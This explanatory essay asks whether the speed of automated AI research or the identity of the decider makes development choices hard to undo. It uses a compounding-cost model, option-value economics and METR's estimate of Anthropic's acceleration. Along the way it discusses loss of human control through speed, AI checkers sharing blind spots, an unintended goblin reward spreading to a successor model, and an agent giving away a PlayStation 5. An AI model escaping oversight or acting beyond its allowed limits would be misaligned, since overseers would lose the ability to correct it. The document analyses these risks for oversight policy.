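# Does speed or the decision-maker make AI development choices irreversible?

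## The claim, and how AI models come to be built by AI

AI companies now use their own AI systems for much of the work of building the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and, in some projects, choose which experiments to run. Each new model inherits choices from the models before it, so a bad choice can spread widely before anyone finds it, and may then be very hard to undo. Many people who worry about this want humans to keep the important decisions. A rival claim is that a bad choice becomes hard to undo because developers build so much on it before anyone notices, and that it matters little whether a person or an AI made it. If that is right, slowing automated research might achieve most of what people want from human decision-making. No author or school defends the claim in quite this form, though parts of it appear in several places.

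Building any large language model involves choosing which documents to leave out of the training data. Suppose a researcher writes a rule that scores web pages for quality and drops the lowest-scoring tenth. The rule mistakenly drops most pages on which people admit to having been wrong, and a model trained on the remaining pages is slightly overconfident. Suppose instead that an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks on a computer, writes the same rule with the same flaw. The two datasets would be identical, and so would the two models, apart from chance variation in training.

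The circumstances of the choice may still differ a good deal. The researcher perhaps spends a week on the rule and mentions it to a colleague over lunch. The agent finishes within the hour and starts on the next of several dozen changes, all of which rely on the filtered data. If the agent's work is checked by other agents that run on the same model, they may share the blind spot that produced the flaw, while the researcher's colleague may not. The example is invented, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, describes companies using language models as judges on a massive scale, including to filter training data.

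### From research to release

A frontier model is at least as capable as any model built so far. Making one takes research, a training run, testing, a period of use inside the company, and release. These steps don't always happen in a strict order. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, introduces a list of over sixty tasks in AI development. It groups them by activity (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) rather than by stage of training, partly because the same task, such as writing code for an experiment, recurs at several stages.

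Research is a search for changes that will make the next model better. Toner and colleagues split the work roughly between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor the experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The choices here are which ideas to test and what will count as an improvement. Most ideas fail, and the ones that work go into the main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stresses that a failure at any step can delay the whole process.

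During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts text well and then, in reinforcement learning, so that it succeeds at tasks for which it receives a reward. Developers choose the data, the tasks and the rewards, and decide when to step in if something looks wrong. There can be a great many of these choices. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have written. The effects of these choices are hard to identify in the finished model. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes models as largely grown rather than designed. Researchers can study particular mechanisms inside a model without being able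 to explain how the whole model works.

Testing comes next, though some of it happens during training. Somebody has to choose which abilities and faults to test for, and what result is good enough. A company that never tests for overconfidence will not find the flaw in the data filter.

The company then uses the model internally, often well before releasing it to the public. This stage matters most for reversibility because the model begins to help make its successor. It may write training code, filter data or grade the answers from which the next model learns. The overconfident model in the example might give higher marks to confident answers, and once the next model has learned from those marks, repairing the original filter no longer removes the fault. At this stage, the company decides what the model may access and which tasks to give it. On release, the company also decides who may use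 the model and with what safeguards, and outside customers start to build on it too.

### Automated AI research in late 2026

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI development, including writing code, proposing and running experiments, and judging results. Epoch AI rates how automated each task on its list is, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves the work.

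Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied this scale to its own research and development. In August 2026 Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none of the work the company measured was at level 5. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

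People still direct most of the work. At OpenAI they set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output of the company's coding agents, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds that no system that companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

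Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. People arguably kept the important decisions in that project, although the agents made nearly all the decisions. The agents would also be the ones to make a choice like the data filter, which looks minor at the time.

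Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process, as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies advanced AI, ties the term to full automation, with no need for human intervention. It is clearest to use the term for the loop in general and add "full" where no human takes part. Recursive self-improvement in the general sense has already begun, but full recursive self-improvement has not, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to achieve it safely.

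As automation increases, work gets faster and people make fewer of the decisions. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Speed alone can also push people out of decisions. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once AI was writing so much of it. The AI Security Institute's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter of 30 November, according to Inc. Russia, that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors that slip through could affect later generations of models. Because speed and the loss of human control increase together, when a heavily automated company makes a mistake it cannot undo, it will be hard to tell from the mistake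 alone which of the two was to blame.

### The two parts of the claim

Decision tempo is the number of consequential development choices that a company or field makes and builds upon per unit of calendar time. Decider identity is whether a human or an AI system makes a given choice. A choice is practically irreversible when undoing it would take more resources than anyone is able or willing to commit, even if undoing it remains physically possible. For example, it is nearly always physically possible for a company to delete a model and train it again from clean data, but the company may not be willing to do so after a year of building on that model.

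The causal part of the claim is that choices become irreversible in practice because of how fast they are made, not because of who makes them. On this account, AI deciders are usually faster than people but don't make choices harder to undo in any other way. Replacing a person with an AI that decides at the same speed should therefore change little. A slow AI decider would leave as much room for correction as a slow human one, and a company of people who could work as fast as AI agents would run into the same difficulties as the agents.

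The claim's policy conclusion is that a rate limit would keep most of the benefit of human decisions. A rate limit is any rule that caps how fast automated research may change frontier models, for instance by making a new model wait before it joins capability research. AI systems could still make the choices under such a rule, but fewer later choices would depend on each one by the time its effects showed.

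The "therefore" needs some care, because the causal part could be true and the policy part false. People may want human deciders for reasons that have little to do with reversibility, such as better choices in the first place or somebody to hold to account, and a rate limit does not obviously provide those. Companies might also evade the limit. Conversely, a rate limit might be a good idea even if who decides matters a great deal. The causal part also assumes that mistakes by AI deciders don't take longer to find than mistakes by people. If they do, more will depend on those mistakes by the time they are found, even at the same tempo, and who decides will matter after all.

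Existing writing on automated research tends to mention both factors without setting them against each other. Toner and colleagues distinguish two ways automation could raise the risks of AI: people understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to deal with improving capabilities. The first is mostly about who does the work and the second about tempo, and the workshop affirmed both concerns. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", of July 2026, leans towards tempo. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, count more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies among its signatories. The signatories want governments to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and they warn that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in MINT Research's *Regulation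 and Frontier Governance*, 2026). A signatory could also believe that humans must keep the decisions. Pachocki treats the two as complements, recommending stronger human oversight together with coordinated slowdowns where confidence in safety requires them. The policy part of the claim takes the more contentious position that they are largely substitutes.

### The argument from loss of control through speed

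The nearest earlier statement is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024 for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
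2. Faster change leaves people with less meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. The ordinary ways of staying safe take time too: noticing problems, responding while they are small, and preparing for the ones that people can foresee.
3. Events could become so fast that human involvement in them is negligible.
4. If humans have no continuing part in choosing the future, the future will probably be bad by human standards.

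Grace and her co-authors illustrate this with a car. Its stopping distance is the distance it travels before the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking, so even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to react. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t*, the car travels *v* × *t* before braking starts. In AI development, speed corresponds to decision tempo, reaction time to the delay before someone notices a bad choice and starts to respond, and the brakes to the means of undoing it.

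In the car analogy, the driver also matters, because one who reacts in half the time can go twice as fast and cover the same distance before braking. Under the causal part of the claim, the driver would matter only through reaction time.

AI Impacts lists four meanings of "speed": AI systems acting faster than the people they replace, new AI systems arriving faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did, AI producing other technologies faster, and society changing faster as a result. The second is closest to decision tempo, and the first is one of its causes. AI Impacts also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observed in 2021 that if little calendar time separates the first serious warning signs from highly capable AI agents, those warnings have less time to influence research and decisions.

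The AI Impacts argument overlaps with the claim but differs from it in the fourth premise. In the AI Impacts argument, speed is dangerous because it removes humans from the process, and their absence makes the outcome bad. According to the claim, speed does damage by letting a great deal accumulate on top of a mistake, and would do the same damage with people in charge throughout. Someone could therefore accept everything AI Impacts writes about speed and still reject the claim.

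The page lists five counterarguments, which vary widely in how much they bear on the claim. The most direct is that AI will probably speed up not only the risks but also their detection and the response to them. In the car analogy, *v* rises and *t* falls, and the outcome depends on which changes more. If AI checkers shortened the delay in proportion to the rise in tempo, no more would be built on a mistake before it was discovered than is now, and high tempo alone would not make choices irreversible.

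Another counterargument is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies do. This affects how much a rate limit is worth, but it does not affect the causal part of the claim, which is about what a high tempo does rather than how high the tempo will go. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, partly supports the counterargument. He expects very rapid progress, but estimates from current data that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

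Grace and her co-authors also list the objection that deliberate steering may not play a large part in whether civilisations survive. If steering achieves little, neither a human decision nor extra time to reconsider an AI's decision helps much, so this objection weakens both the policy part and the case for human deciders. The objection that extinction is extremely rare, and so requires strong proof, has little bearing on the claim, which is about how hard it is to undo development choices and doesn't depend on any premise about extinction.

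The remaining counterargument is that the reasoning would justify alarm about many technologies, and it is unclear whether it picks out the ones worth worrying about. This breadth also makes the claim testable. If speed makes choices irreversible regardless of who decides, the effect should appear in other fast-moving fields where people made every decision. A fast-moving field where mistakes were still easy to correct would count against the claim.

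## How a choice becomes too costly to undo

Some development choices can't be undone no matter how slowly development moves, while others stay easy to undo for a long time. The claim about speed applies mainly to the choices in between, which become harder to undo before anyone knows that something is wrong.

Every loss is irreversible in one sense because time runs in one direction, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. A company that wastes a month on a failed training run never gets the month back. Practical irreversibility is narrower because it depends on how much effort and money people can and will spend to undo a choice, and it comes in degrees. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes how far an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it from how far they could reverse it by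 trying. Both matter for AI models. A fault confined to one model fades when the company replaces that model with a better one, but if the fault has passed to the replacement, someone has to remove it.

### What developers can take back

During training, developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. If something goes wrong in the sixth week, they can restore the copy from the fifth week. They lose a week of computing time, along with any good changes they made that week. This only works if they saved a copy before the fault arose. If a flawed data filter was in place from the first day, it affects every checkpoint, and the developers would have to start again.

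A company can also withdraw a release. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, it can switch the model off in an afternoon, but customers who built products on it will have to find a replacement.

A company can't withdraw a model once its weights leak, because it can't recall the copies. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and pass it on. Similarly, a company can retract a paper that describes a method, but people who have read it still know how the method works. Leaks and publications like these are irreversible even if nobody has built anything that depends on them.

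Some actions in the outside world are equally final. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, gives the example of one keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. Actions with low stakes can be final too. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how an AI agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal gave away a PlayStation 5. They call the financial losses trivial, and a company can absorb many irreversible mistakes of that size.

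Irreversible actions currently seem to be rare among AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent runs code, sends a message or uses another program. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers could see each one only in isolation, not how the calls combined into longer pieces of work. The second limitation is serious for development choices. An agent's edit to a data filter is reversible, since anyone can restore the old version of the file. But whether anyone can restore the situation before the edit depends on what the company did with the filtered data afterwards, which a count of single steps doesn't capture.

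Later work matters most on the practice of training a new model on an older model's outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in detail. While training its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. A later audit compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers that contained them. The habit then appeared in answers where nobody had asked for that personality. OpenAI also used some of the models' answers as training examples to imitate, which made further mentions of goblins more likely.

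OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. The new model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. A search of its training examples found many of the creature words. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, discouraging these words.

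It was easy to retire the personality but hard to remove its effect on the successor. Retraining GPT-5.5 from scratch would have been an absurdly expensive way to remove a verbal habit, so OpenAI masked the fault and repaired the data for later models. The fault was practically irreversible in one model but not in the whole line of models. A more serious fault would have justified spending more, though it might also have been much harder to spot than the word "goblin".

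### A model of the point of no return

A small model helps show how the work needed to undo a choice depends on the pace of development. The choice itself counts as one unit of work, which for the data filter might be the effort of rewriting the rule and running it again. If the work built on the choice grows at a steady compounding rate *g* per week, there are *e*^(*gt*) units of it after *t* weeks, where *e* is about 2.718. A *g* of 0.1 means growth of roughly 10% a week.

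Undoing each unit costs *c*. The correction time *L* is the time it takes for someone to notice the bad effect and respond. The total cost of undoing the choice at that point is *c* × *e*^(*gL*). If the company is able and willing to pay at most *B*, the choice is practically irreversible when

*c* × *e*^(*gL*) > *B*.

Dividing both sides by *c* and taking natural logarithms gives *gL* > ln(*B*/*c*), or

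*L* > *T*\*, where *T*\* = ln(*B*/*c*) / *g*.

*T*\* is the point of no return. If the company corrects the mistake before *T*\*, it can afford the repair.

Suppose the company would pay up to 100 times the cost of undoing the original choice, so *B*/*c* = 100 and ln(*B*/*c*) is about 4.6. Suppose also that it takes eight weeks to find a mistake and respond. These numbers and those in the worked examples that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

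| Compounding rate *g* (per week) | Time for dependent work to double | Point of no return *T*\* | Cost of undoing after 8 weeks | Within the budget of 100*c*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 weeks | 46 weeks | 2.2*c* | Yes |
| 0.2 | 3.5 weeks | 23 weeks | 5.0*c* | Yes |
| 1 | 5 days | 4.6 weeks | about 2,980*c* | No |

Every row has the same mistake, budget and correction time. At the two lower rates the company repairs the damage at modest cost, but at the highest rate the repair would cost about thirty times what it is willing to pay. With an eight-week correction time, the repair stays within budget as long as *g* is below about 0.58, the rate at which dependent work doubles every eight and a half days.

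A bigger budget helps less than one might expect, because the point of no return depends on the logarithm of *B*. If the company would pay ten times as much, that point would move from 46 weeks to 69 at the lowest rate, but only from 4.6 weeks to 6.9 at the highest, and the company would still miss it. If AI agents cut the repair cost *c* to a tenth, the point of no return would move by the same amount.

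The budget also depends partly on circumstances. A company will presumably pay more to remove a dangerous fault than a silly one. But if it thinks a rival is about to overtake it, it may be unwilling to spend even a few months on a serious repair. Two companies could make the same mistake at the same speed and find it equally soon, yet only one might regard it as irreversible.

### Slower work or faster detection

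In the model, *g* and *L* affect the cost of undoing a choice only through their product, so halving the compounding rate reduces that cost as much as halving the correction time. In the bottom row of the table, the company could keep its choice reversible by slowing down until *g* was below 0.58, by finding and fixing mistakes within 4.6 weeks, or by some combination of the two. The product *gL* corresponds to speed times reaction time in the stopping-distance argument, but the cost grows exponentially with *gL*, while a car's distance grows only in proportion to speed times reaction time.

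A higher tempo therefore does no harm if correction speeds up to match. Suppose *g* rises from 0.1 to 1 and automated monitoring cuts *L* from eight weeks to 0.8 weeks (between five and six days). Their product is 0.8 before and after, so undoing the choice still costs 2.2*c*. In the model, this is AI Impacts' counterargument about faster detection.

All of *L* would have to shrink, though, and part of it may not. Suppose six of the eight weeks are spent on detection, which automation speeds up as much as the research, and the other two on people agreeing what to do, which automation doesn't speed up. At *g* = 1, detection takes 0.6 weeks and *L* is 2.6 weeks, so undoing the choice costs about 13*c*, which the company can still afford. At *g* = 3, detection takes 0.2 weeks and *L* is 2.2 weeks, but the cost is about 735*c*. If the two weeks of agreeing can't be shortened, the company can't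 safely raise *g* above 2.3, even if it detects every mistake instantly.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set out the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. One criterion for including a risk was that its harms would be "instantaneous or irremediable", and AI self-improvement qualified as potentially irremediable because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track. Once a model could fully automate AI research, the rules required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach that threshold if it was an agent better at research than human scientists, or if it had brought about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and the faster pace had lasted several months.

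The fivefold speed-up measures tempo, and the stated worry was that existing oversight would no longer be able to identify and deal with new risks. In the model, *g* rises fivefold and *L* stays the same, which is the step from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. The research agent is closer to a sign of who decides. OpenAI treated either sign as sufficient, so the framework doesn't help separate the two explanations.

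The model leaves out a good deal, including any limit on growth. Exponential growth can't last, because at *g* = 1 one unit of work would become about 4 × 10²² units within a year. The amount of dependent work must level off by the time everything the company does depends on the choice. If it levels off below a hundred units, the choice in the example never becomes practically irreversible, however fast the company works. Growth might also be slower than exponential from the start. If dependent work grew by one unit a week, the company would have 99 weeks to find the mistake.

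How much the company has built by the time it corrects a mistake depends on the speed of research multiplied by the correction time, even if growth isn't exponential. This assumes that speeding up research makes the same things happen in the same order, only faster. The trade-off between slower work and faster detection therefore holds for other growth curves, but the particular values of *T*\* do not.

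Decision tempo also differs from the compounding rate. Tempo is how fast a company makes choices overall, while *g* is how fast the work that rests on one choice grows. A company that makes a thousand choices a week in separate projects has a high tempo, but *g* may be low for each one. If it makes a thousand changes to one shared dataset and trains every later model on the result, *g* will be high. Within a single line of models, a higher tempo probably raises *g*, since each model inherits so much from the one before. Still, a company could lower *g* without slowing down by keeping some projects independent of each other or by keeping model-written text out of most of its training data.

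The model is also of little use for choices that are final at once. If a company publishes an AI model's weights, *T*\* is effectively zero, so no correction time is short enough. A slower pace can still give people a chance to stop such a choice before anyone acts on it, but it does not make the choice easier to undo afterwards.

### Where the decider comes back in

The formula has no term for whether a human or an AI decides. Who decides can still make a difference by changing how often choices are bad and how long the bad ones take to find.

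Suppose a company makes 1,000 choices, 2% of them are bad, and 5% of the bad ones go uncorrected past the point of no return. The company then makes one practically irreversible mistake on average (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05). If a different decision-maker, human or AI, got only 1% of choices wrong at the same speed, the average would fall to half a mistake. Each mistake would be just as hard to undo, so the causal part of the claim still holds. But the policy part is weaker, because a rate limit lowers the 5% and doesn't directly change the 2%.

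A difference in correction time would also weaken the causal part. In a hypothetical example, people's mistakes take eight weeks to find and fix, and an AI system's take 24, perhaps because the automated checkers miss the same errors it does. At *g* = 0.2 the point of no return is 23 weeks, so the company can afford to undo the person's mistake but not the AI system's, even though both made the same choice at the same tempo. It can afford to undo both at *g* = 0.1 and neither at *g* = 1. With these numbers, who made the choice affects whether the company can afford to undo it only when *g* is between about 0.19 and 0.58.

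Slowing down could make up for the longer correction time, but if *L* is three times as long, *g* has to be a third as high to keep the cost of undoing where it was. If nobody ever found the AI system's mistakes, then under the formula no positive rate of compounding would be slow enough to limit that cost. It would stay limited only if growth levelled off.

Human involvement can also make a choice either easier or harder to undo. Requiring people to approve new work slows it down, which lowers *g*, but if the same people have to approve every repair, *L* goes up. A company that has limited human attention and wants its choices to stay as reversible as possible might therefore let AI systems roll back changes freely but require human approval for new ones.

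### What waiting is worth

The discussion so far assumes that the choice has already turned out to be bad. A company that has yet to choose also has to consider what it could learn by waiting. Economists worked out this logic in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases, a planner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages will commit too readily, even if the planner doesn't particularly dislike risk.

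Suppose a planner can make an irreversible commitment now or wait one period. Committing now gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 15 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, the same as not committing at all. If the planner waits, they will know which outcome is coming before they decide. They will commit and gain 10 if the news is good, or do nothing and get 0 if it is bad. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the next period. Later benefits count for slightly less, so with a discount factor of 0.9 this is worth 5.4 today.

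The 5.4 comes entirely from learning, because a planner who waited and learned nothing would face the same gamble in the second period, with the same expected value of 0. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set the idea out formally. Let *X* be the later value of having held back and *Y* the later value of having committed, where either may be uncertain. The option value is

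E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]),

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The left-hand term is what the planner gets on average by choosing after the news, and the right-hand term is the best that the planner can do by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who has seen the outcome can always stick to the original plan. In the example it is 6 − 0 before discounting.

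Fisher and Hanemann also apply the formula to a partly hypothetical case, a tract of Mexican mountain land where a wild relative of maize grows. Breeders might use the plant to develop a perennial crop. On their assumptions, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion if the land is developed and only $0.763 billion if it is preserved, yet preservation still has an option value of $0.328 billion. The land should be developed only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop it for any positive margin. The option value doesn't rule out development, but it is large enough to change a close decision.

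Waiting is not always right in the simpler example either. As the probability of the good outcome rises, the planner has less to learn by waiting, and the loss from delay matters more. At 15/16, or about 94%, committing now and waiting are equally good, and above that the planner should commit. The gamble breaks even on average at 60%, so the gap between 60% and 94% gives some idea of how much irreversibility raises the probability needed to justify committing.

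Option value can be combined with the model of compounding. Suppose that the news arrives after eight weeks whether or not the company has committed, and that a company that has committed can then pay some amount *k* to undo the choice and avoid the loss of 15. Ignoring the discount on *k*, committing now is worth 6 − 0.4*k*, compared with 5.4 for waiting, so it is better to commit if *k* is below 1.5. Let *k* be the cost of undoing from the model, with *c* = 0.5:

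- At *g* = 0.1, *k* is 1.1 and committing is worth about 5.6. The company should go ahead.
- At *g* = 0.2, *k* is 2.5 and committing is worth 5.0. The company should wait.
- At *g* = 1, *k* is about 1,490. The company would rather take the loss of 15 than pay that, and committing is worth 0, as it was when nobody could undo the choice at all.

The gamble is the same each time, but the best decision depends on the compounding rate. At a given rate, the best decision is the same for a person and an AI system, provided that both learn equally fast and act sensibly on what they learn.

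### When waiting teaches nothing

Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns in the first period does not depend on how much land the planner develops. In an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), they call this "independent learning". This assumption suits the maize case, where botanists can study the plant without building on its habitat. But the argument for delay can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. Charlier examines this case in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

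While an AI model sits unused, researchers can develop better tests and tools for finding its faults. But some faults only show up when people use the model at scale or when a successor trains on its outputs, and a company that stopped everything for eight weeks would learn nothing about those.

A pilot is often a workable middle course between acting immediately and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, compares these three options. Waiting keeps the company's options open but builds no capability inside it, while a pilot lets the company learn about its own situation before making the larger decision. In the two-period example, suppose that waiting alone reveals nothing and that a small trial costing 0.5 would reveal the outcome. The trial is worth 5.4 − 0.5 = 4.9, and waiting without it is worth 0. A developer might similarly train a small successor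 on the new data, or let the new model do capability research in one isolated project. This is a reason to prefer rate limits that leave room for experiments to a complete stop.

The same paper repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a sequence of decisions is an option only if there is a real decision left to make at the end. If a company would release its model after eight weeks whatever the tests found, those weeks have no option value, though they might have other uses.

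The theory also assumes that the decision-maker understands the value of waiting, so it may again matter who decides. *Metis AI* argues that standard expected-value optimisation, which the paper takes to underlie most AI systems, treats each decision as a one-off calculation and will systematically give too little weight to keeping options open. That would be a reason to want humans to decide even when decisions are made slowly. But the paper bases this argument on how such systems are designed and does not measure how agents behave. Human planners can make the same mistake, and Arrow, Fisher and Henry were trying to correct planners who ignored the prospect of learning more later.

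The limited evidence on agents is mildly encouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. It is also much easier for an agent to learn to ask users what they meant than to learn to hold back a promising change to a training run because its effects might show up in the next model.

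### Choices that come in degrees

The result about waiting is most secure for all-or-nothing choices. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined how expecting better information before a second decision affects the first. If the first decision is a yes or no and yes is final, as with publishing a model's weights, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for no.

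Many choices are about how much to do, and the result is less general for these. Epstein found that it still holds for a planner who converts farmland into highways a bit at a time, if the planner's benefits in each period depend only on the land use in that period. It can fail when the first decision affects later benefits more directly. In one of his examples, a person divides a fixed amount of wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods, with an uncertain return on the later savings. Expecting better information about that return gives the person a reason to save more, because they will have a chance to use the information, but also a reason to save less, because they expect to be better off later. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambles over a given share of their wealth. Expecting the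 information increases saving if this measure is below 1, reduces it if the measure is above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1.

In another of Epstein's examples, a firm must order its machines before it knows the price of its product, but it can hire workers later, when it knows more. If it expects better information about the price, it may order more machines or fewer, depending on the technology. An AI company that orders computing hardware long before it knows how good its next model will be is in much the same position.

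Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) reached a similarly qualified result for a product whose consumption might cause damage later. In their model, expected scientific progress leads people to cut back early only if their "prudence" is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence is roughly how much they set aside when the future becomes riskier, and absolute risk aversion measures how much they dislike gambles over fixed amounts.

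Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have overstated the importance of these exceptions. They argue that the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary, so the case for holding back may survive even when the conditions fail. They re-examine Epstein's firm using a different definition of flexibility and conclude that the effect holds there after all. They accept two exceptions as real, but describe them as rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher was defending a result he had helped to discover, but the argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on his judgement.

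The disagreement matters for rate limits because they can restrict the speed of research to varying degrees. If Narain and colleagues are right, expecting to learn more will usually favour a stricter limit. On Epstein's account, it could also favour a looser one, since a company that expects to know more soon has less reason to hold back now.

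## How fast development choices compound today

To measure the compounding rate *g*, a company would have to trace how much of its later work depends on each earlier choice. No company seems to have published such a figure, so outsiders have to use how fast a company's models improve and how much code it produces as substitutes. Both have risen sharply at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

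METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, made the most detailed outside estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and internal surveys.

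The public part of the case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

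That judgement covers only well-specified tasks. The index favours work that a computer can check, and results on such work can overstate a model's ability. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. However, the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

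METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. But METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

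Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

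An earlier staff figure, a fourfold productivity gain, is already hard to believe if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that AI would have to be worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, including the hours they spend thinking or in meetings, which the essay considers very unlikely.

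Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

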